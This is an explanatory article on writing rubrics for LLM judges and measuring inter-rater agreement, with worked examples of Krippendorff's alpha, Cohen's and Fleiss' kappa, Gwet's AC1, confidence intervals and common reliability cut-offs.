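# Designing and revising rubrics for LLM judges and measuring inter-rater agreement

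## What are rubrics, judges and inter-rater agreement?

A rubric is a set of written criteria and instructions for grading a piece of work. Teachers have long used rubrics to mark essays, and AI developers now use them to grade chatbot answers. Each separately stated requirement in a rubric is a criterion, and whoever applies the rubric is a rater. A rater can be a person or an LLM judge ("judge" for short). An LLM judge is a large language model prompted to grade or compare texts. Large language models are the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Inter-rater agreement is how far different raters give the same item, such as one chatbot answer, the same grade.

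Agreement gets so much attention because open-ended writing has no answer key. A program can check whether a sum is correct, but it can't check in the same way whether an explanation is helpful. If two careful readers grade the same answer with the same rubric and disagree, the grade depends partly on who read it. Agreement doesn't show that the grade is correct, though, because both readers could be wrong.

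### One answer, graded twice

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Will 2100 be a leap year? Explain briefly." The chatbot replies: "Yes. Leap years come every four years, and 2100 divides evenly by four, so February 2100 will have 29 days." A short rubric for such replies might have three criteria, each with a grade of pass or fail:

1. The answer to the user's question is correct.
2. The reply gives a reason.
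3. The reply is no longer than three sentences.

A person looks up the leap-year rule for the first criterion. In the Gregorian calendar, a year divisible by 100 is a leap year only if it is also divisible by 400. The year 2100 is not, so the reply fails the first criterion. The person hesitates over the second criterion because the chatbot gave a reason, but a false one, and decides that a false reason should not count. The third criterion is easy to judge because the reply has two sentences.

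A judge does the same job from a prompt. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) presents an open-source toolkit for this kind of grading. Its default prompt gives the model one criterion and the text to grade, and tells it not to let the text's overall quality influence the verdict. The model must return "met", "unmet" or "cannot assess", with a one- or two-sentence explanation that cites the text. The software sends a separate request for each criterion. Given the leap-year reply, a judge might fail the first criterion and pass the other two, because "2100 divides evenly by four" counts as a reason whether or not it is a good one.

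| Criterion | Person | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Fail | Fail |
| Gives a reason | Fail | Pass |
| Three sentences at most | Pass | Pass |

The two raters agree on the first and third criteria. They disagree on the second, but neither has misread it, because its wording doesn't specify whether the reason has to be true.

Small gaps like this can move the final score a good deal. To get a single number from several criteria, the usual method, which Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write out as a formula, is to multiply each criterion's score by a weight and add up the results. Dividing by the total weight puts the score between 0 and 1:

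score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃) / (w₁ + w₂ + w₃)

Suppose a pass counts as 1 and a fail as 0, and correctness has weight 3 while the other two criteria have weight 1 each. The person's grades then give a score of 1/5, or 0.2, and the judge's give 2/5, or 0.4, because they graded one ambiguous criterion differently.

### Kinds of rubric and kinds of grade

The leap-year rubric is analytic, meaning that the rater grades each criterion separately. With a holistic rubric, the rater considers all the criteria together and gives one overall grade. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) takes both terms from the education literature and uses an essay as an example. A rater with a holistic rubric would rate the essay's "quality", while a rater with an analytic one might rate its fluency and organization separately.

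An analytic rubric makes disagreements easier to find. If the two raters above had given overall marks of 2 and 3 out of 5, the marks would not have shown that they disagreed about a false reason. Rao and Callison-Burch add that separate grading lowers the risk of a halo effect, in which one strong impression influences every grade. But splitting a quality into parts can change what is measured. Huynh and colleagues used a well-known collection of student essays that has a holistic rubric from one source and analytic rubrics from another. Grades from both are called essay quality, but the holistic rubric mentions awareness of the audience, which the analytic ones leave out, and the analytic ones include a grade for conventions, which raters using the holistic rubric must ignore.

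Grades come in several kinds too. The simplest is pass or fail. Ordered scores allow for degrees. The judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training AI research assistants, scores each criterion from 0 to 4. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had judges score whole answers from 0 to 100, with a description for each band of about twenty points. Other grades are unordered categories. In Rao and Callison-Burch's test set of 100 chatbot conversations, one criterion sorts replies into "too brief", "too verbose" and "just right", and neither fault ranks above the other.

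What counts as a disagreement depends on the kind of grade. Scores of 3 and 4 are close, while a pass and a fail contradict each other. Four criteria in the same test set have ordered scores. On these, a judge matched the reference label (the one grade per item used as the standard for checking a judge) exactly 38 to 58 percent of the time and came within one step of it 85 to 93 percent of the time. Whether that is a good result depends on whether a one-step difference matters for the intended use.

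Raters can also grade by preference, which means picking the better of two answers. They then don't have to decide what a 7 means, but their choices don't show how much better the winner is. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, gave two small OpenAI models pairs of good answers to 29 questions. When the models scored the answers one at a time, the average gap within a pair was 0.19 points on a ten-point scale for one model and 0.36 for the other. When asked to choose between the same answers, the models still picked winners. A reader who saw only those choices might think the winners were clearly better.

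### Four comparisons

"The raters agree" can mean at least four different things, depending on who the raters are.

When people grade the same items separately and agree, that is evidence that the rubric's wording leads different readers to the same verdict. Agreement is most useful when measured separately for each criterion. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) had three law students grade a model's written analyses of free-speech cases. The students disagreed in only 11 of 240 cases on whether a required step of the legal reasoning was present. They agreed less on how thorough each step was, scoring within one point of each other on a scale of 1 to 5 87 percent of the time. Agreement between people also provides a standard for the LLM judge, since it would be odd to expect a judge to match people more closely than they match each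 other.

Comparing a judge with people tests whether the judge could stand in for them. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a benchmark of undesirable behaviour in AI models, a judge and the human annotators gave the same verdict in 86.7 percent of comparisons, while pairs of annotators did so in 88.9 percent. On that rubric, replacing an annotator with the judge would lower agreement only slightly. The result may not carry over to other annotators, so a claim that a judge agrees with humans means little unless we know which humans. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) compared one judge with experts and with crowdworkers on 1,600 summaries that both groups had rated. It measured correlation, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they have no linear relation. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of the three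 experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of the five crowdworkers.

Comparing two judges shows whether a result depends on which judge is used. Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same pass-or-fail criteria to reports from three AI research tools. The two judges agreed on 78.5 percent of 2,793 verdicts, and in 452 of the 600 disagreements, Gemini passed what Claude failed. Both judges ranked Google's tool above OpenAI's, but the lead was statistically significant only with Claude as the judge. Judges that agree with each other may still disagree with people. Raina and colleagues found three judges that agreed with one another far more than they agreed with the students.

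The last comparison, self-agreement, is how often a rater gives the same grade when it rates an item again. Language models often change their grades because they usually pick their words partly at random. Yagubyan had each model compare each pair of answers 50 times. On average, 13.6 percent of verdicts differed from the model's most common verdict, and on one question 56 percent did (ties were allowed, so the most common verdict could fall short of half). The order of the two answers also varied at random, so some of these differences may be due to order rather than chance. Either way, a single verdict on a close pair is weak evidence of what the same judge would decide next time.

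Low self-agreement is a warning sign, but high self-agreement is only weak evidence that a judge is good. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that a judge that always preferred the first answer would agree with itself perfectly. They found milder cases among 21 real judges. Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, scored above 0.95 on their measure of repeatability, where 1 is perfect, but it also had the strongest position bias of the group. When pairs were shown in both orders, it preferred the answer in one position about 69 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for an unbiased judge.

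### Agreeing and being right

Reliability is how consistent grades are when the same or different raters repeat the rating. Validity is how well grades measure the quality they are meant to measure. All four comparisons provide evidence about reliability. The comparison with people can also provide evidence about validity, but only to the extent that those people's grades are right.

Raters can agree perfectly and still be wrong. For example, two raters might grade ten replies about whether 2100, 2200 and 2300 are leap years, with correctness as the only criterion. Five replies say the year is a leap year, and five correctly say it is not. Both raters believe every fourth year is a leap year and don't know that most century years are exceptions, so they pass the five wrong replies and fail the five right ones. They would do the same a week later. All twenty verdicts are wrong, yet Krippendorff's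 alpha, an agreement measure that allows for chance, is 1, its highest value. A third rater who knew the rule would lower alpha, despite being the only one to grade the replies correctly.

When two raters apply pass-or-fail criteria that have a right answer, their rate of agreement limits how accurate they can be on average. If they agree on 80 percent of items, their average accuracy can be at most 90 percent, because only one of them is right on each of the other items. It could be as low as 10 percent, if they are wrong wherever they agree. At full agreement, it could be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, so agreement on its own does not rule out errors. In practice it is still some evidence of accuracy, because people who work independently seldom make the same mistake on every item. It is weaker evidence when the raters share a source of error, such as the same half-remembered school rule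 or, for two LLM judges, similar training data.

Validity can also fail when every verdict is correct. If the leap-year rubric lacked its first criterion and covered only the reason and the length, raters could rightly pass the reply on both, and a false answer would get full marks. Rao and Callison-Burch use the term content validity for whether a rubric's criteria cover what they should. Even perfect agreement between raters can't show that a criterion is missing, because they all work from the same list.

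### Where the methods come from

Most of these methods are older than language models. In content analysis, people called coders sort newspaper articles, interviews or other texts into categories, following shared written instructions. Krippendorff explains in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, a guide for users of one text-coding program, that researchers measure reliability because unreliable data make an analysis less likely to reach valid conclusions. The rubric itself comes from essay marking, as does the distinction between holistic and analytic grading.

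In language annotation, people label words and passages so that researchers can train and test language software. The field took its agreement statistics from content analysis. *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* criticized researchers on discourse and dialogue for supporting their labels with several different statistics, none of them easy to interpret or compare, and recommended the kappa statistic that content analysts already used. Artstein and Poesio's later survey, *Inter-Coder Agreement for CL*, states the assumption behind all such methods, which is that agreement between coders about which category each item belongs to is evidence of reliable data.

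Measuring agreement matters more now that many benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare AI models, rely on judges for their scores. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), one such benchmark, compared its judge with experts before relying on it. On one of its three measures, the judge matched the combined verdict of five experts on 92 percent of 892 checks. On all three, it agreed with the experts about as well as they agreed with each other.

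Judges also supply rewards for training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, each answer earns a numerical reward, and training makes high-reward answers more likely. The reward can be a rubric score. *DEEPRUBRIC* divides its judge's 0-to-4 scores by four and uses the result as part of the reward, and Rao and Callison-Burch paid their judge's provider about $12 for 50 steps of such training. When grading is this cheap, nobody is going to pay people to check every grade. The judge in *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) agreed with human annotation on 89.3 percent of 664 rubric items and disagreed on about 70. Scattered errors of this kind may partly cancel out over a long training run, but consistent ones do not. A judge that counted every fourth year as a leap year would reward the chatbot each time it wrongly said that 2100 will be one.

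## How is Krippendorff's alpha calculated?

Two raters who toss a coin for every pass-or-fail grade will agree on about half the items without reading any of them. A plain agreement rate gives them credit for that. Krippendorff's alpha removes the credit by comparing how much the raters disagree with how much they would disagree if their grades had nothing to do with the items. Its inventor, Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form as

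alpha = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. If the raters never disagree, Dₒ is 0 and alpha is 1. If they disagree exactly as much as chance predicts, the two quantities are equal and alpha is 0. An alpha of 0.62 means that the raters disagreed 38 percent as much as chance alone would predict.

### Observed and expected disagreement

Dₒ and Dₑ are both averages over pairs of grades, as *Recent Developments in Reliability Analysis* (Krippendorff, 1992) shows in deriving them. For pass-or-fail grades, each is the probability that two randomly drawn grades differ. For Dₒ, we draw one grade from all the grades, then another grade for the same item. For Dₑ, we draw the second grade from all the remaining grades, whatever item they belong to.

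Suppose two raters grade ten chatbot replies. They both pass four replies, both fail four, and disagree on the other two, so Dₒ is 2/10, or 0.20.

To find Dₑ, pool the 20 grades, which are 10 passes and 10 fails. If the first slip is a pass, the 19 slips left are 9 passes and 10 fails, so the chance of drawing a different grade is 10/19, or 0.526. The chance is the same if the first slip is a fail. This gives

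alpha = 1 − 0.20 / 0.526 = 0.62

The second draw is from 19 slips because a grade can't form a pair with itself. This correction matters mostly in small samples, where, according to Krippendorff, some older measures are too low.

The expected disagreement, Dₑ, depends only on the grades the raters gave, so adding a grade to the rubric doesn't change it if nobody uses that grade. If nearly all the grades are passes, two drawn at random will usually match, and Dₑ will be small.

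*Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025), which applies alpha to LLM judges, describes Dₑ as the result of randomly permuting grades among raters. That wording can mislead, because the permutation has to move grades from one item to another. If two raters who disagree on a reply swap their grades for it, the reply still has one pass and one fail, so the disagreement stays the same.

### The coincidence matrix

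With more raters or grades, the pairs are easier to count in a table. Krippendorff's table, the coincidence matrix, has one row and one column for each grade. Each cell records how often the row's grade and the column's grade occur together on the same item.

An item with two grades goes in twice, once in each order. A reply that one rater passes and the other fails therefore adds 1 to the pass–fail cell and 1 to the fail–pass cell. A reply that both raters pass adds 2 to the pass–pass cell. The ten replies above produce this matrix:

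| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| **Fail** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 | 20 |

The matrix counts grades, so its total is 20 even though there are only ten items. The off-diagonal cells contain the disagreements and sum to 4, and 4 out of 20 is again 0.20. We use the row totals, 10 and 10, to calculate Dₑ.

The coincidence matrix doesn't record which rater gave which grade, so a third rater only adds more pairs to count. An ordinary cross-table, with one rater's grades in the rows and the other's in the columns, would need another dimension for the third rater.

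An item with m grades has m(m − 1) ordered pairs, and each pair gets a weight of 1/(m − 1). Suppose three raters grade a reply pass, pass and fail. The six ordered pairs are two pass–pass, two pass–fail and two fail–pass. Each has a weight of one half, so the reply adds 1 to each of those three cells. It contributes 3 in total, the number of grades it received. Without the weights, a reply with five grades would contribute 20 pairs and a reply with two grades only 2, so the first would count ten times as much despite having only two and a half times as many grades.

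To see the weights at work, add a third rater to the ten-reply example. This rater grades only one of the two disputed replies, and passes it. That reply now has the grades pass, pass and fail, and the matrix becomes:

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pass** | 9 | 2 | 11 |
| **Fail** | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| **Total** | 11 | 10 | 21 |

Dₒ is 4/21, or 0.190. Dₑ is (11 × 10 + 10 × 11) / (21 × 20), or 0.524. Alpha rises from 0.62 to 0.64.

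The same steps work for any set of grades. Let o(c, k) be the number in row c and column k, n(c) the total of row c, and n the grand total. Let d(c, k) be the squared distance between grades c and k, which for pass or fail is 0 if they match and 1 if they don't. Then, adding up over every cell of the matrix,

Dₒ = (1 / n) × sum of o(c, k) × d(c, k)

Dₑ = (1 / (n(n − 1))) × sum of n(c) × n(k) × d(c, k)

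### How far apart are two grades?

The distance determines how seriously alpha treats each kind of disagreement. Three versions cover most rubrics.

| Distance | Value of d(c, k) | Kind of grade |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 0 if the grades match, otherwise 1 | Categories with no order |
| Ordinal | (half of n(c) + all grades given between c and k + half of n(k))², or 0 if the grades match | Ranked grades with steps of unknown size |
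| Interval | (c − k)² | Scores with equal steps |

Nominal distance suits labels such as "too brief" and "too verbose", where no mismatch is worse than any other. With interval distance, a disagreement between 1 and 3 counts four times as much as one between 1 and 2. Ordinal distance measures how far apart two grades are by how many of the grades raters gave lie between them, so the steps between grades don't have to be equal.

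Suppose two raters score five answers from 1 to 3, and their pairs of scores are (1,1), (2,2), (3,3), (2,3) and (1,2). The coincidence matrix is:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| **2** | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| **3** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 |

With nominal distance, Dₒ is 4/10, or 0.40. To find Dₑ, we multiply the row totals for each pair of different grades, add the products, and double the sum to cover both orders. Dividing by 10 × 9 gives Dₑ = 2 × (3×4 + 3×3 + 4×3) / (10 × 9) = 0.733. Alpha is 1 − 0.40/0.733 = 0.45.

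With interval distance, Dₒ is still 0.40, because both disagreements are one step wide. But Dₑ grows to 2 × (12×1 + 9×4 + 12×1) / 90 = 1.333, because chance would also produce some disagreements between 1 and 3, which now count four times as much. Alpha rises to 1 − 0.40/1.333 = 0.70 because the raters were never two steps apart.

Ordinal distance depends on how many times each rating appears, so it takes an extra step to calculate. Before squaring, the distance from 1 to 2 is half the number of 1s plus half the number of 2s, or 3/2 + 4/2 = 3.5. The distance from 2 to 3 is also 3.5. The distance from 1 to 3 is half the number of 1s, plus all four 2s, plus half the number of 3s, or 3/2 + 4 + 3/2 = 7. The squared distances are 12.25, 12.25 and 49. This gives Dₒ = 4 × 12.25 / 10 = 4.9 and Dₑ = 2 × (12 × 12.25 + 9 × 49 + 12 × 12.25) / 90 = 16.33, so alpha is again 0.70.

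The ordinal and interval results match because 49 is four times 12.25, just as 4 is four times 1. Only these ratios matter, because multiplying every distance by the same number multiplies both Dₒ and Dₑ by that number and leaves alpha unchanged. The choice of distance therefore makes no difference to pass-or-fail grades, which have only one distance to measure.

The two results usually differ when raters use some grades much more than others. Krippendorff illustrates this with six ranks that raters used 9, 13, 10, 5, 0 and 3 times. The ordinal distance is 11 between the first two ranks and 2.5 between the fourth and fifth. Alpha squares these distances, so a disagreement between the first two ranks counts about 19 times as much as one between the fourth and fifth.

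Switching from nominal to ordinal or interval distance can lower alpha as well as raise it. If the last two pairs in the example had both been (1,3), nominal alpha would have been almost unchanged at 0.44, but ordinal and interval alpha would have been only 0.10.

The choice of distance can matter as much in real data. *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data* (Hayes and Krippendorff, 2007) gives an example in which five people rated 40 newspaper articles about a political challenger, from 0 for articles that made the challenger look like a sure loser to 3 for a likely winner. Alpha was 0.48 with nominal distance and 0.76 with either ordinal or interval distance. The gap is this large because about 95 percent of the disagreement in the coincidence matrix is between neighbouring grades.

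It is safer to choose the distance based on what the grades mean, before looking at the results, because a researcher who has seen them could be tempted to report whichever version is highest. Krippendorff points out that comparing versions afterwards can still show whether the raters treated the grades as a scale or as separate categories.

Haldar and Hockenmaier chose a distance function to suit the type of grade when they measured the self-agreement of three openly available judges. They ran each judge three times on the same items and treated each run as a separate rater. For labelling summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their source, they used nominal distance, and alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. For choosing the better of two conversations, they used ordinal distance, with a tie in the middle, so switching from one conversation to the other lowered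 alpha more than switching to a tie. On that task even Qwen 3 reached only 0.56, and it gave the same verdict in all three runs on 61.3 percent of items.

### Missing grades, negative values and identical grades

Raters often leave some grades missing because they run out of time or answer "cannot assess". Alpha uses the pairs that remain. An item with only one grade has no pairs, so its grade is left out of the whole calculation, including n and Dₑ. Krippendorff works through an example with four raters and twelve items, where 7 of the 48 possible grades are missing. One item has only one grade, so the calculation uses 40 of the remaining 41. Alpha is 0.74 with nominal distance and 0.85 with interval distance.

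However, the formula doesn't account for why a grade is missing. Suppose one of the raters in the ten-reply example had found the two disputed replies difficult and skipped them. Both replies would have dropped out of the calculation, and alpha would have been 1 instead of 0.62, making the raters look perfectly reliable.

Alpha is negative when raters disagree more than expected by chance. If two raters disagree on all ten replies, Dₒ is 1, Dₑ is still 0.526, and alpha is −0.90. A result like that suggests a systematic problem, such as one rater taking 1 as the best score and the other taking it as the worst. Chance can also make alpha negative, although Krippendorff wrote in 1992 that only systematic disagreement can. If grades are shuffled at random among items, alpha averages exactly 0, so if some shuffles give a positive alpha, others must give a negative one. In a small sample, a value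 slightly below 0 may therefore be due to chance, just as a value slightly above 0 may be.

Alpha is undefined when every grade is the same. If both raters pass all ten replies, observed and expected disagreement are both 0, so the formula divides 0 by 0. The raters agree, but the sample contains no evidence that they can tell a good reply from a bad one. This case is easy to mistake for perfect reliability. In *ReCal error log entry #1*, a note on a program that calculates agreement measures, Freelon (2008) first reasoned that alpha would be 1 because Dₒ was 0. Freelon corrected the note and the program in 2009 after a colleague pointed out the error.

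If one of the two raters then changes a single grade to a fail, alpha becomes 0 because Dₒ and Dₑ are both 0.10, even though the raters still agree on nine replies out of ten. Skewed samples like this are the main reason alpha and percent agreement can seem to contradict each other.

### Percent agreement, Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa

For two raters and nominal grades, percent agreement is 1 − Dₒ, written as a percentage. In the ten-reply example, it is 80 percent. Hayes and Krippendorff object that the measure has no meaningful zero. Raters who grade at random will still agree on some items, and how many depends on the grades they use. In one of Krippendorff's examples, two people agree on six out of ten items, but alpha is only 0.095.

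Cohen's kappa and Fleiss' kappa both correct for chance by starting from agreement:

kappa = (Aₒ − Aₑ) / (1 − Aₑ)

Here Aₒ is the observed agreement and Aₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Since agreement is 1 minus disagreement, the formula equals 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ for nominal grades. The measures differ in how they estimate Aₑ.

Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and its chance agreement, Aₑ, depends on how often each rater gives each grade. Aₑ is the sum, over all grades, of the share of items the first rater gave that grade times the share the second rater gave it. If the two raters in the ten-reply example each passed five replies and failed five, Aₑ is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.60. The basic version treats all disagreements alike, but Cohen later proposed a weighted kappa that can count some as worse than others.

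Fleiss' kappa works with two or more raters and requires the same number of grades for every item. Its observed agreement is the share of rater pairs that agree on an item, averaged over all items. A reply graded pass, pass and fail scores 1/3, because only one of its three pairs agrees. To estimate chance agreement, it pools all raters' grades, squares each grade's share and adds the squares. Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, as Artstein and Poesio explain. Scott's pi is an older measure for two raters that also pools their grades.

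Because alpha pools the grades too, nominal alpha and Fleiss' kappa are nearly the same. The only difference is that alpha draws its chance pairs without putting the first slip back. Krippendorff gives the relation between alpha and Scott's pi, and it also holds for Fleiss' kappa when no grades are missing:

alpha = kappa + (1 − kappa) / n

In the ten-reply example, Fleiss' kappa is 0.60, and 0.60 + 0.40/20 gives 0.62, the alpha found above. The gap is wider in very small samples and negligible with thousands of grades. For example, if three raters grade four replies, and one reply passes unanimously, one fails unanimously, one passes two to one and one fails two to one, Fleiss' kappa is 0.33 and alpha is 0.39.

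Cohen's kappa can differ from the other two much more when one rater is stricter. For example, two raters might both pass two replies, both fail two, and disagree on the remaining six. The table compares this case with the original example.

| Ten replies, two raters | Percent agreement | Cohen's kappa | Fleiss' kappa | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two disagreements, one in each direction | 80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
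| Six disagreements, three in each direction | 40 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Six disagreements, all in the same direction | 40 | 0.12 | −0.20 | −0.14 |

In the bottom row, one rater passes eight replies and the other passes two. Raters with such different pass rates would seldom agree by chance, so Cohen's kappa uses a lower figure for chance agreement and comes out positive. Hayes and Krippendorff consider this a serious flaw, because a systematic difference between raters is a form of unreliability and shouldn't raise the score.

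However, Cohen's kappa reflects a real pattern in the ratings, because the lenient rater passes every reply that the strict rater passes. The two may agree on which replies are better and differ only in how good they think a reply must be to pass. Alpha counts all of that difference as disagreement. That makes sense if either rater might grade a given reply, since six of the ten replies would pass or fail depending on who graded them.

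## Which agreement measure should be used, and how high is high enough?

Agreement measures can give opposite impressions of the same grades, especially when nearly every item gets the same grade. Suppose two raters grade ten replies. Both pass eight of them, and each rater passes one of the other two while the other rater fails it. Percent agreement is 80%, Krippendorff's alpha is −0.06, Cohen's kappa is −0.11, and Gwet's AC1, which is meant for such lopsided data, is 0.76.

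### When nearly every item passes

The gap comes from their estimates of chance agreement.

| Measure | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.80 | Not used | 80 percent |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.80 | 0.81 | −0.06 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.80 | 0.82 | −0.11 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.80 | 0.18 | 0.76 |

For alpha, the pool contains 18 passes and 2 fails. Two grades drawn at random from it differ with probability 2 × 18 × 2 / (20 × 19), or 0.19, and the raters differed slightly more often, on 0.20 of the replies. For kappa, each rater has a pass rate of 0.9, so chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / 0.18. Both values are below 0 because the raters never failed the same reply.

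The statistical consultant Gwet's AC1 defines chance agreement differently, assuming that raters guess only on items they find hard. It also assumes that few items were hard if the grades are lopsided. With 90 percent passes, the estimated share of guesses is 4 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 36 percent. Half of all guesses between two grades match by luck, so chance agreement is 0.18. With observed agreement of 0.80, AC1 is (0.80 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.76. If passes and fails are equally common, chance agreement is 0.5, and AC1 equals kappa when both raters have the same pass rate. AC2 extends AC1 to ordered scores and gives partial credit for near misses.

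Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, prefer AC2 to alpha for skewed ratings. They compared six judges with human raters on legal search at Bloomberg, using scales from 1 to 4. GPT-4o scored 0.70 on alpha and 0.78 on the version of AC2 that penalizes large gaps most, and Mistral scored 0.52 and 0.70. AC2 gave the judges higher scores than alpha but ranked them in almost the same order. GPT-4o came first on all seven measures in the comparison, so any of them would have led to the same choice of judge.

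Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) report a more extreme case in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*. They had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about chatbot responses in English and five translations, and measured whether each judge gave the same verdict in every language. One question was whether the chatbot had refused to answer. For requests such as financial advice, which the chatbot almost never refused, Google's Gemma 3 gave matching verdicts 99.89 percent of the time, yet alpha was 0.00. A single stray "yes" among the 1,800 verdicts (300 responses in six languages) would produce exactly those two figures. For requests involving violence and crime, which the chatbot often refused, the match was slightly lower, 98.36 percent, but alpha was 0.96.

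The alpha of 0.00 doesn't show that Gemma can't recognize a refusal, because the advice responses contained almost none. When grades hardly vary, the data don't support a high coefficient. This is the core of Krippendorff's reply to critics who object to low alphas in such cases. *Reliability in Content Analysis* (Krippendorff, 2004) treats their objection as one of several misconceptions about reliability measures.

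That objection applies to AC1. Two raters who each passed 90 percent of replies at random would agree on about 82 percent of them. Their AC1 would be about 0.78, higher than the 0.76 in the example, while alpha and kappa would be close to 0. AC1 may describe the raters better if we already have good reason to think they are competent, but we can't use it to establish that they are.

The better remedy is to grade more items that are likely to fail. If the raters fail the same ones, alpha will rise. This sample will have more fails than usual, so its pass rate and percent agreement don't apply to ordinary replies. Until there are enough fails, the counts (eight items both raters passed, none both failed, and two they disagreed on) are more informative than any coefficient.

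### Five names for one number

Reporting several coefficients for pass-or-fail grades usually adds no further evidence of agreement, because most of them have the same value. *Agreement Metrics for LLM-as-Judge Evaluation* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) shows that this is true of Pearson's, Spearman's and Kendall's correlations, the phi coefficient and the Matthews correlation coefficient. Spearman's correlation, for example, is Pearson's correlation applied to ranks. With only two grades there are only two ranks, and replacing the grades with their ranks doesn't change the correlation.

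Kappa is closely related. Let a be the number of items both raters pass, d the number both fail, and b and c the numbers that only the first or only the second rater passes. With n items and pass rates p₁ and p₂,

correlation = (ad − bc) / (n² × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)))

kappa = 2(ad − bc) / (n² × (p₁(1 − p₂) + p₂(1 − p₁)))

Kappa and the correlation are equal when the raters have the same pass rate. When their pass rates differ, kappa is closer to 0, unless both coefficients are 0. In the earlier example, where a lenient rater passed eight replies and a strict one passed two of the same eight, kappa was 0.12 and the correlation was 0.25. A gap like that is a sign that one rater is stricter, but it doesn't show which one, because swapping the raters changes neither number. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend publishing the four counts along with percent agreement and kappa.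 If a criterion has only one grade in the sample, they recommend reporting its counts and marking the coefficient as not available, instead of dropping the criterion or entering a 0.

They also surveyed 24 papers on LLM judges. Those that reported several correlations mostly did so for scores on a longer scale, where the coefficients differ and the right one depends on what the scores are for. A judge that gives every essay one point less than a human grader correlates perfectly with that grader but never gives the same score. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, therefore reports three measures: rank correlation, because its purpose is to rank AI systems; the average size of the judge's deviation, to expose a constant offset; and kappa at the pass mark.

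Judges can do well at ranking systems and poorly on single items. *Judging the Judges* (2025) collected many sets of LLM relevance labels for search results. The sets produced similar rankings of the search systems, but their kappa on individual labels varied much more. In *EUDAIMONIA*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 ranked the tested models almost identically (rank correlation 0.975), but their kappa on single responses was only 0.56, and GPT-5.4 found more violations than Claude in every model. This level of agreement is good enough for finding the best model, but not for using each verdict as a training reward or publishing a violation rate.

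### Averages and margins of error

When a rubric has several criteria, there are at least three ways to combine its verdicts into one agreement figure. Suppose an LLM judge and a person grade 100 replies for correctness and agree on 90. Twenty of the replies also need a safety warning, and the two graders agree on that criterion for 10 of those 20.

- Per decision: pool all 120 verdicts. Agreement is 100/120, or 83 percent.
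- Per criterion: average the two criteria's rates, 90 and 50 percent. Agreement is 70 percent.
- Per item: work out whether each reply passes overall, then compare those results. If a reply must meet every criterion that applies to it, agreement could be 80 percent, with each of the 20 disagreements changing the result of a different reply. It could also be 90 percent, if all the disagreements about warnings concern replies that both raters fail for incorrectness anyway.

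Pooling is especially risky with kappa. If two raters each pass a random 90 percent of replies on an easy criterion and a random 10 percent on a hard one, kappa is about 0 on each criterion. In the pooled verdicts, though, the raters agree 82 percent of the time and have an overall pass rate of one half, so kappa is (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64. That score reflects only the difference in difficulty between the two criteria, which both raters recognize. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting all three averages when a rubric has more than a handful of criteria.

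Each of these figures also has a margin of error. If two raters each pass half of 100 replies and agree on 80, kappa is 0.60, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.44 to 0.76. With 400 replies, the interval would be half as wide.

The usual way to find such an interval is the bootstrap. A program draws 100 replies at random from the 100 graded ones, putting each back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the coefficient for this sample and repeats the process a thousand times or more. The interval covers the middle 95 percent of the results. Gwet has also derived a formula for alpha's sampling variance, which avoids resampling.

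When a rubric has several criteria, the program should draw whole replies, each with all its verdicts. A judge that misreads a reply may get four criteria wrong at once. Drawing the verdicts separately would count that one misreading as four independent errors and make the confidence interval too narrow.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The best-known cut-offs, 0.667 and 0.80, come from content analysis. In a 1969 study of violence on television, Krippendorff and others reported on categories with reliability above 0.80 and drew only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. Krippendorff later offered this policy as a guideline for other researchers, and *Assessing agreement on classification tasks* passed it on to language researchers in 1996. Krippendorff advises setting the standard according to how serious the consequences of a wrong conclusion would be.

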